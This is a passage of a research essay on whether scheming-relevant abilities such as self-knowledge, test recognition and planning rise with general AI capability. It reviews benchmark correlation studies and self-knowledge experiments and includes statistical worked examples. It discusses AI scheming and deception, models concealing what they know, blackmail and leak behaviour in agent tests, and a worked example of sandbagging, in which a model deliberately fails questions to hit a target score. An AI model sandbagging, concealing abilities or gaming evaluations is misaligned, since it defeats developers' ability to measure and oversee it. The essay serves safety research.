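The deep and contingent worlds are extremes, and abilities could differ in how much they depend on general capability. The earlier formula can represent this by giving each ability its own weight, $x_b = \lambda_b g + e_b$, with $\lambda_b$ near 1 for abilities that follow the index and near 0 for those that don't.

Ordinary abilities seem to differ in how much they depend on their own training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on data from one of four domains and then tested it in all of them. Its mathematics accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain it had trained on. Science scores improved somewhat after training on other domains, while logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the training data came from the same domain. Testing only mathematics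 or only puzzles would therefore have given a misleading picture of how well training generalises.

The scheming-relevant capabilities that follow the index may be the ones developers already pay to improve. On that guess, planning would follow it most closely, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks, and test recognition would follow it least. Self-knowledge would fall in between, since users benefit from a model with well-calibrated confidence but not from one with knowledge of how its developers test it. The argument that situational awareness is general knowledge applied to oneself gives nearly the reverse order, with test recognition near the top and planning last. The intermediate view therefore has two versions, which differ on which abilities to worry about. Evidence on planning and test recognition should distinguish them better than further analysis of ordinary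 benchmarks.

### Where the views part

The views disagree on three points that researchers can test.

One test is whether scores still agree among models released at the same time. If a single ability raises the others, a model that is ahead of its contemporaries on the ECI should also be ahead in self-knowledge. If each ability needs its own training, there should be no such link, unless the developers who spend the most on the abilities in the index also spend the most on self-knowledge. Scores on ordinary benchmarks still agree after the trend over time is removed, though less closely. When Krakauer removed it, the average correlation between five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%, although the uncertainty range includes no reduction.

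Model size complicates this comparison. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard is largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that the average correlation in those scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. This result doesn't clearly favour either view. Larger models do better at many tasks without separate work on each, as in a deep world, but the agreement between scores then depends on developers continuing to make models larger.

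The views also differ on pace. If abilities need separate training, each should speed up or stall with developers' priorities. Pace is hard to compare across tests because it depends on their design, but the four-axis refit partly gets around this by using people as a common yardstick. In late August 2026, the best models were at about the level of skilled generalists on both the fluid and agentic axes. If recent trends continue, they will pass a committee of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027, but on the fluid axis they will have reached only the level of a single expert, in spring 2027. This suggests the two abilities are improving at different speeds, but the margins of error are wide and the human scores on the agentic axis come from a handful of measurements.

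Finally, the views disagree about whether training one ability changes only that ability. Results so far are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model that learned to use code on mathematics problems also got better at questions in other subjects, such as physics and biology. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improved mathematics, but the same data moved two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding programming data improved programming but did not help on every task. The effect of training therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

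Burnell and colleagues found signs of a trade-off across finished models. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Instruction tuning may lower scores on language-modelling tests because it moves a model away from the plain next-word prediction that those tests measure.

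Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on a scheming-relevant capability. They could train a model to recognise tests and see whether its other scores rise, or train it on ordinary tasks and see whether it gets better at recognising tests. The second experiment matters more for forecasts, because developers train models on ordinary tasks at scale.

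## Correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability

Without running training experiments like these, researchers can compare the scores of finished models. Many benchmarks are meant to measure something other than general capability, such as ethical understanding or resistance to misuse. In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked how closely scores on these benchmarks follow general capability. None of the benchmarks was written to test a scheming-relevant capability. The study is still relevant because the benchmarks, like tests of scheming-relevant capabilities, were expected to measure something separate from general capability, and because its method would work for a new test of self-knowledge.

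### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started by making two tables of benchmark scores, one for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and one for 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Each table has a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MedQA (medical licensing questions). The figures below are for chat models unless stated otherwise.

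They then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and used each model's score on the first principal component as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56. If the twelve weights were equal, each would be $1/\sqrt{12}$, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 3.46. So Mixtral was roughly 1.4 standard deviations better than the average model across the benchmarks, and Qwen about 2.2 worse.

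The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8%. Ren and colleagues also report that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the component's share would be

$$\frac{1+11\times 0.675}{12} \approx 70\%$$

The 70.8% is therefore nearly the same finding as the average correlation. The general component is large in recent models too. Zhu, who also used twelve benchmarks, found that it accounts for 79.4% of the variation in the July 2026 leaderboard, but the benchmarks and models differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

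In the last step, Ren and colleagues reversed the safety benchmarks' scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then computed the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. They also computed each benchmark's rank correlation with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

With 26 models, these correlations are imprecise. Under the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0 to 0.7 for a measured correlation of 0.4, and about 0.64 to 0.92 for one of 0.82. Both intervals are too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent and several come from the same family.

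### Results from the models of 2024

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 82.2% is a rank correlation of 0.822.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
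| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

GPQA is on the list because researchers had used it to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It clearly tests capability, so its high correlation with general capability is a useful check on the method.

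ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had an 82.2% correlation with general capability, about as high as that of the benchmarks used to define general capability. By the calculation above, a typical one of those twelve benchmarks should correlate with the component at about $\sqrt{0.70}$, or 0.84, partly because the component is computed from them.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its correlations with capability are negative because it is scored so that higher means safer, which gives a model a high score for answering badly. Reversing a scale only changes the sign of a rank correlation, so the models' accuracy on WMDP correlates with capability at between +81.1% (chemistry) and +87.5% (biology). WMDP and ETHICS are at opposite ends of the table, but the knowledge each one tests rises with capability. For sycophancy, the negative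 correlation means that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

The WMDP result is the most relevant to scheming. WMDP tests knowledge of how to make weapons, which developers don't sell and some try to remove, yet WMDP scores rose with the general capability score. If this correlation depended only on what developers chose to train, one would expect it to be weaker. But WMDP overlaps with the benchmarks that define the general score, since a model that has learned a lot of biology for MedQA and MMLU has learned much of what the biology part of WMDP covers. None of those twelve benchmarks overlaps as closely with a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

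All these figures describe old models. The most capable model in the published selection of scores came out in spring 2024, and the least capable has half a billion parameters. The figures are best read as a record of how abilities correlated in that period.

### Tests of knowledge and tests of propensity

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but they gave opposite results. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI measures its propensity to gain power or cause harm when it has the chance.

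This distinction matches the one between the ability and the inclination to scheme. It suggests that a test of whether a model *can* recognise an evaluation or predict its own performance should behave more like ETHICS, while a measure of how often a model deceives may or may not rise with general capability, as two studies illustrate. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a deception game, 12 models' honesty on a separate test had almost no relation to how often they won as the impostor (a rank correlation of −0.175). *DecepEval* (2026) finds that the link between capability and rates of deception varies by type of task.

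However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring, and their results show why. TruthfulQA is supposed to reveal a tendency to repeat falsehoods, which sounds like a propensity, but its correlation with general capability was 81.2%, and 69.7% even among base models. A model must know the truth to choose to tell it, so in practice the benchmark mostly rewards knowledge.

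The propensity tests also partly measure ability. A model must work out which answer a user prefers before it can repeat it back, so a weak model that misses the hint will seem less sycophantic. Similarly, a model that plays MACHIAVELLI's games badly may gain little power whatever its inclinations. Part of each negative correlation could therefore reflect greater skill rather than worse propensities. If so, the −66.8% for sycophancy would be weak evidence that the ability to read what another party wants, which is close to strategic reasoning, rises with capability. The study has only one score per model on each test, so it cannot separate skill from propensity.

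Another problem with MACHIAVELLI, which Ren and colleagues note, is that its scores changed little from one model to another. A rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so it can be strong even when the most and least capable models behave almost alike.

Safety training could also distort the results for propensities. Later models are usually more capable, and their developers have often had more time to train out bad behaviour. If capability makes a model more sycophantic and safety training makes it less so, the correlation reflects only the net effect and can change sign when developers change their priorities. Safety training is less likely to distort results for knowledge, although developers can train a model to withhold what it knows.

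### Calibration gives two answers

The closest thing in the study to a scheming-relevant capability is calibration, a narrow piece of self-knowledge that measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two standard ways, and found correlations with the models' accuracy of 95.5% for one and 20.1% for the other.

The first measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. The second is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which compares each level of confidence with the share of answers that are right at that level. Let $c$ be a model's confidence in its answer and $p_c$ the share of such answers that are correct. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

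$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part. The second part does not measure whether the confidence is appropriate, and it shrinks as a model's answers become reliably correct.

Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right and always claims 80% confidence, while model B gets 60% right and always claims 60%. Model B's confidence is exactly right and model A's is ten points too low. Scoring only the confidence in the chosen answer, the results are:

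| | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Lower is better on both metrics, so model A does better on the Brier score, because it knows more, and model B does better on RMS calibration error. Across models, the Brier score is almost a second measure of accuracy. It also correlated far more strongly with general capability than RMS calibration error did among base models (98.6% versus 2.5%) and image classifiers (98.5% versus 15.2%).

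Someone could thus report 95.5% to show that self-knowledge tracks general capability, or 20.1% to show the opposite, from the same models and questions. Ren and colleagues recommend the RMS calibration error, which is right for separating calibration from accuracy. But it is not a good measure of self-knowledge either, because Model B gets a perfect score even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A scheming system would need to predict which particular deceptions would succeed, and a model could be perfectly calibrated on average without being able to do that. The 20.1% is therefore weak evidence that self-knowledge develops separately from general capability.

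### Models from 2025 and 2026

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks. The models range from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and averaged the rank correlations within and between groups, rather than computing a capability score.

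For four safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour), benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, ignoring the sign. The average difference was small, at 0.04 both overall and among the 27 models released before October 2024, and 0.06 among the 26 released later. The unsafe behaviour group is the closest to scheming. It contains WMDP, a sycophancy test and a set of questions about advanced AI risks, and it was again strongly negatively correlated with capability. The results for the later models thus broadly match those of Ren and colleagues for this group, although two of its three tests come from the earlier study.

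Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions. One of the most capable models in the study therefore seemed to know little about weapons. A test of a scheming-relevant capability could similarly underestimate a model that declined to say whether it was being tested.

Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, tended to correlate more than two benchmarks about the same concept. In a joint regression, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). A multiple-choice test of self-knowledge might therefore correlate with MMLU partly because both are multiple choice. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions in two formats.

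*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) studied AI agents, using the average of MMLU and GPQA as its measure of capability. One test put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, avoiding this behaviour correlated with capability at −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Adding 19 newer models moved the correlation to −0.16, and among those 19 alone it was +0.07. The interval for the change includes zero, so the relationship may not have changed, but the earlier figure was not a reliable guide to the newer models.

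A small sample also misled them about two of their safety measures, which seemed to trade off against each other across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but not across 18 (+0.02). When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. Many studies of scheming-relevant capabilities test fewer than ten models, so their correlations are suspect for the same reason.

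Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation with general capability depends on the metric, as it does for calibration. R-Judge asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Models' accuracy on safe records barely correlated with their MMLU scores (0.16), but the average of their accuracies on safe and unsafe records correlated much more strongly (0.71).

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often models make unsafe choices in areas such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated these ratings as a measure of *alignment* rather than capability, and they correlated with capability at 62.1%. A weak correlation with LMArena ratings is therefore weaker evidence about general capability than a weak correlation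 with a broad capability index would be.

None of these later studies correlates a test of self-knowledge, evaluation awareness or strategic reasoning with general capability. The closest they come to testing planning is a set of multi-turn retail tasks that Wang and colleagues used to measure success at ordinary work. Scores on these tasks correlated with the study's capability measure at 0.60 across 20 models. No one appears to have repeated Ren and colleagues' analysis with scheming-relevant capabilities in place of the safety benchmarks. The evidence has to come from separate studies of each ability, which mostly use different models.

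### How a shared trend produces a high correlation

Suppose that someone did run the analysis. Release dates could mislead them, as in the earlier example of nine models, and a smaller example with actual scores shows where the high correlation comes from and how to correct for it. The results come from three generations of two models each:

| Generation | Model | General score | Self-knowledge score |
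|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | B | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | D | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | E | 30 | 34 |
| 3 | F | 32 | 30 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, slightly higher than the figure for ETHICS, although within each generation it is −1.

The overall correlation is high because both scores rise by about ten points from one generation to the next, while models of the same generation differ by only two points on one score and four on the other. Adding more generations with the same pattern raises it further. With $g$ generations of two models each,

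$$\rho = 1-\frac{6}{4g^2-1}$$

which gives −1 for one generation, 0.6 for two, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for five. The relationship between the two abilities is the same in each case. Only the period covered has changed.

Benchmarks that cover a short period are therefore more informative. Epoch AI gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that some models rank differently on different benchmarks.

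The models Ren and colleagues tested don't span many years, but they differ greatly in size, which spreads out their capability scores much as a longer range of release dates would. The scores reflect both date and size. Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, while Llama-3 8B Instruct, nearly the same size but released nine months later, scored 1.10. Llama-3 70B Instruct, released on the same day as the 8B model, scored 4.58. A rank correlation across the whole set combines the effects of date and size with any link between the abilities themselves.

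If general capability and self-knowledge scores both rise ten points with each generation, a forecaster who knows the next generation's general scores can predict its self-knowledge fairly well, provided that whatever drives both trends continues. But the forecaster could not use this shared trend alone to predict which of next year's models will have the most self-knowledge, or what will happen if developers start to improve general capability in a new way.

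### Removing the trend with residuals

Subtracting the trend's prediction from each score and comparing the residuals corrects this problem. In the invented example, the generation 1 averages are 11 for general score and 12 for self-knowledge. Model A is 1 below average on general score and 2 above average on self-knowledge, and model B is the reverse. These differences are the same in the other generations. The correlation between the residuals is −1, which the overall correlation of 0.83 had hidden.

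The residuals depend on which prediction one subtracts. Suppose an analyst instead fits a straight line that predicts self-knowledge from the general score. The line accounts for 87% of the variation, and the residuals for models A to F are +2.5, −3.4, +3.0, −3.0, +3.4 and −2.5. Their signs alternate perfectly, with the less capable model of each generation above the line and the more capable one below it. An analyst who looked only at the size of the residuals would miss this pattern and could easily dismiss them as noise, because they are small compared with the 24-point range of the scores.

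Real models don't come in tidy generations, so researchers usually predict each score from release date and correlate the residuals. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the two scores, and $r_{xt}$ and $r_{yt}$ are their correlations with release date, the correlation after removing date is

$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

For an overall correlation of 0.82, the result depends heavily on how closely the scores follow the calendar. The table assumes that both correlate with release date equally:

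| Correlation of each score with date | Correlation left after removing date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

If a study reports only an overall correlation of 0.82, readers can't tell whether models released around the same time show a strong link or almost none.

We can do a similar calculation for ETHICS, controlling for training compute instead of date. ETHICS correlated with capability at 0.822 and with training compute at 0.816. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability for base models. If the same figure held for chat models, controlling for compute would reduce the correlation between ETHICS and capability to about 0.23. But this adjustment also removes most of the variation in capability. The same calculation gives 0.19 for GPQA, which is a capability test and correlated with compute at 0.772.

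Residual correlations can understate a general ability. If developers build one general ability by using more training compute, then compute causes the shared rise in abilities, and subtracting its effect removes the rise the analyst wants to detect. Controlling for release date is safer, because time passing does not make a model more able, but release date also partly stands in for compute. A weak residual correlation therefore counts less against a single general ability than it first seems to, while a strong one is good evidence that two abilities are linked.

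Residuals can also show whether several tests of the same ability share something beyond general capability. Wang and colleagues converted scores to ranks, predicted each safety measure from capability, and correlated the residuals. Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests still correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, so they appear to measure a common property that capability does not explain. By contrast, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found not to rise with capability, and most of them hardly correlated with one another, with the exception of three jailbreak tests. Tests that do not track general capability therefore do not necessarily measure the same separate ability.

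If self-knowledge develops independently of general capability, scores on two different tests of it should still correlate after controlling for capability in both. For future work, Desai and colleagues propose this kind of adjustment, in which the first principal component is subtracted from every benchmark.

These analyses require more data than an overall correlation does. In the invented example, self-knowledge scores differ by ten points between generations but by only four between models within a generation. If each score had a standard error of three points, the trend across generations would still be obvious, but the difference within a generation would be about as large as its standard error of 4.2. Three reversals out of three would also be unremarkable, since coin tosses would produce them one time in eight. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 18 models they could reliably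 detect only correlations of about 0.62 or higher. To detect a residual correlation of 0.5 as reliably, researchers would need about 29 models, all tested on the same questions and released close enough together that date hardly matters.

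## Whether self-knowledge improves as models become more capable

Most studies of self-knowledge include too few models for an analysis of residuals, but they test self-knowledge directly, and several compare weaker models with stronger ones. An early result favoured the view that one general ability raises all the others, but most later results do not.

### Larger models judged their own answers better in 2022

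*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) compared four Anthropic models that differed mainly in size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia, arithmetic, programming and other questions, then saw one of its own answers and gave a probability that it was correct. In almost all cases, larger models judged their answers more accurately. Keeping only the answers that a model rated above 50% raised its accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models. This suggests that models improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

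The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories. These scores also generally rose with model size.

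Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way might learn how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. To check, they compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, so the predictions at least partly reflected self-knowledge. Much of the later evidence also has the problem of separating self-knowledge from general question difficulty.

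### Predicting success before starting a task

Newer models do not show the same steady gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers ordered the models in each family by capability, measured as their average score on four benchmarks: GPQA, a harder version of MMLU, and two programming benchmarks, one of which supplied the 1,140 tasks.

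Every model was overconfident, meaning it expected to solve more tasks than it did. Overconfidence fell at every step up in capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models. Overconfidence can fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. For example, if a model always predicts an 80% chance of success and goes from solving 40% of tasks to solving 60%, its overconfidence halves even though its predictions haven't changed.

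AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a model gives higher estimates to the tasks it can solve. Most models did better than chance, but AUROC did not rise with capability among the Llama and GPT models. It appeared to rise among the Claude models, though most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude family may have been catching up.

The test was large enough to detect a modest gain. If a model solves about half of the 1,140 tasks and its AUROC is 0.65, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.68. The comparison was also biased towards finding a link, because more capable models in a family are usually newer, so any improvement in self-knowledge over time would have looked like an effect of capability. The lack of a trend in two of the three families is therefore fairly strong evidence against a close link between general capability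 and this kind of self-knowledge.

The Claude exception fits the view that each ability depends on its own training. Anthropic, where Kadavath and colleagues worked, may do more than its competitors to train models to judge their own abilities. This is a guess, because Barkan and colleagues did not test why the model families differ.

### When failure is costly

A scheming system would have to decide whether to attempt a deception, not just estimate its chances of success. The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closer to this situation. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model could decline any of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one, and the model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

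If a model accepts a share $s$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

$$\frac{s-f}{2}$$

in dollars. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, and one that knows exactly which tasks it can solve earns 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates as it gained experience, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. This can happen when a model becomes more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 90% of those it can't, which earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it starts to require a higher estimated chance of success, the shares might fall to 65% and 35%, which earns 15 cents per contract.

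Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience. More capable models tended to learn better from it, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The models' decisions were consistent with their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were worse than they could have been.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks take many steps, and re-estimated their chance of success after each step. Only four models' final estimates, made after submitting an answer, separated successes from failures significantly better than their first estimates, although the models had learned more about the task by then. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident.

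The first two experiments switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a task privately before estimating its chances of success. This might have put the strongest models at a disadvantage, but reasoning models did no better than the others in the third experiment, where they could reason before each step.

Overconfidence would also make sandbagging harder. Suppose a model wants to score 50% on a test and believes it can solve 80% of the questions, but can actually solve only 60%. It would try on 62.5% of the questions, because $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, and fail the rest on purpose. Its score would be $0.625 \times 0.6$, or 37.5%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets by enough for developers to notice.

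### Knowledge of oneself and knowledge of AI systems

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict behaviour other than whether they solve a task. They used nine evaluations, which covered bias, misuse, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, among other things. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under various conditions. The sycophancy test, for instance, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of several exam subjects such as law. The researchers asked each model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the actual rates.

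The study used twelve model entries, made up of six small or mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The models also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well three kinds of answer predicted a model's behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
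|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. The +0.35 may partly reflect averaging, since the average of several models' answers is less noisy than one model's. In a fairer comparison, which predicts one model at a time, each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models.

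A new teacher may correctly predict that she will lose her temper more often on Friday afternoons than on Monday mornings. But if the prediction is just as accurate for every other teacher in the school, it describes teachers in general. She could learn more about teachers and make better predictions without learning anything about herself. Similarly, a model that has read a lot about AI assistants can predict which situations will make an assistant give in to a user. Its predictions count as self-knowledge only if they fit its own behaviour better than that of other models.

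Whether a model *could* show self-knowledge depends on how much models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If $r$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was about 97% for some tests of agents following company policy, but only about 4% for accuracy on exam subjects, because models find much the same subjects hard.

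Models that saw the exam questions predicted their own accuracy across subjects with a correlation of +0.43. This may not reflect self-knowledge, because their answers about AI agents in general predicted their accuracy almost as well (+0.40), and other models' actual accuracy predicted it much better (+0.83). The earlier study by Barkan and colleagues had no such control, so its better-than-chance AUROCs may largely reflect knowledge of which programming tasks are hard for any model.

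Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-knowledge from smaller models to frontier ones. They compared the two groups on the four evaluations that needed only text answers, because on the others some frontier models behaved almost identically in every condition. Frontier models described their own behaviour more accurately by only 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When the models saw the exact questions, the correlation was +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar say that this does not prove the groups are equal, and a gain of 0.17 would be large next to the scores in the table. But where frontier models did improve, their predictions about AI agents in general also improved.

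On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The models may have been concealing what they knew, in which case their scores are a lower bound on their self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by letting models report only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so they never had to admit to a particular one. The predictions still carried no signal, which makes concealment less likely, although the researchers could not rule it out.

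### Training a model to predict itself

Specific training can produce self-knowledge that general capability does not. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of their hypothetical answers, such as whether a number they would give would be even or odd. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

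The researchers then trained pairs of models to predict the answers of one model in the pair. Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall and had trained on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar looked for this kind of advantage in models without such training and did not find it. The Llama result suggests that a stronger model is not automatically better at predicting a particular model, even when it has trained on that model's behaviour.

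It is less clear what the advantage means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Song and colleagues argued in later work that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself. The gains were also narrow. Trained models struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories, and did no better on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before.

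### Detecting changes inside the network

Lindsey tested a more direct form of self-knowledge, whether a model can report on its own internal activity. To find a pattern representing each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", he recorded the network's activity when a prompt mentioned the word and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the word and had reported the injection before mentioning it, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

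Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. They succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. From this, Lindsey suggests that overall improvements in intelligence aid introspection. But Opus 4 and 4.1 are so closely related that they are nearly one data point, and success did not correlate strongly with capability among the other models.

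Post-training made a large difference. Models trained only to predict text had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained not to refuse did better. Differences between released models therefore reflect both what the models can detect and what their developers trained them to say.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while copying out an unrelated sentence. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and the difference was typically larger in earlier, less capable models. He speculates that introspection could help with more advanced deception, but his results give only weak grounds for expecting introspection to grow with general capability, since they come from one company's models and a task unlike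 ordinary use.

### Scores that combine many kinds of awareness

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 15 abilities. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and newer models tended to score higher, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. The overall score can rise without any gain in self-knowledge, because it includes abilities that ordinary benchmarks already measure, such as inferring causes and understanding what other people believe. The trend therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Barkan and colleagues.

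Scores on some tests of self-knowledge can rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. In one test, a model answers hard questions and later says whether it could answer each one, and its score is the share of these judgements that are right. A model that always says yes scores 30% if it answers 30% of the questions correctly, and 50% if it learns enough to answer 50% correctly. Another test is a questionnaire on which models rate their own ability to reflect, and higher ratings earn higher scores whether or not they are accurate.

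Models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at listing which facts they had used to solve a problem, and less consistent in answering personal questions, such as what their favourite ice cream is. This is notable because both abilities are part of the overall score, which should push their correlations with it upwards. However, neither result is strong evidence about self-knowledge. The first test counts only problems that the model solved, so stronger models may face a harder set. The second penalises a model for varying its answer to a question that has no true answer.

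Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from general capability. They point to models that do about equally well on LMArena or GPQA but differ in awareness, and highlight the pair with the largest gap. For LMArena, that pair is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, with a reported gap of 24.2. This can't be a difference in points, because the awareness scores of all 18 models lie within 20.3 points of one another. Even with the right number, the most extreme pair would not show how closely awareness and benchmark scores are related across all the models.

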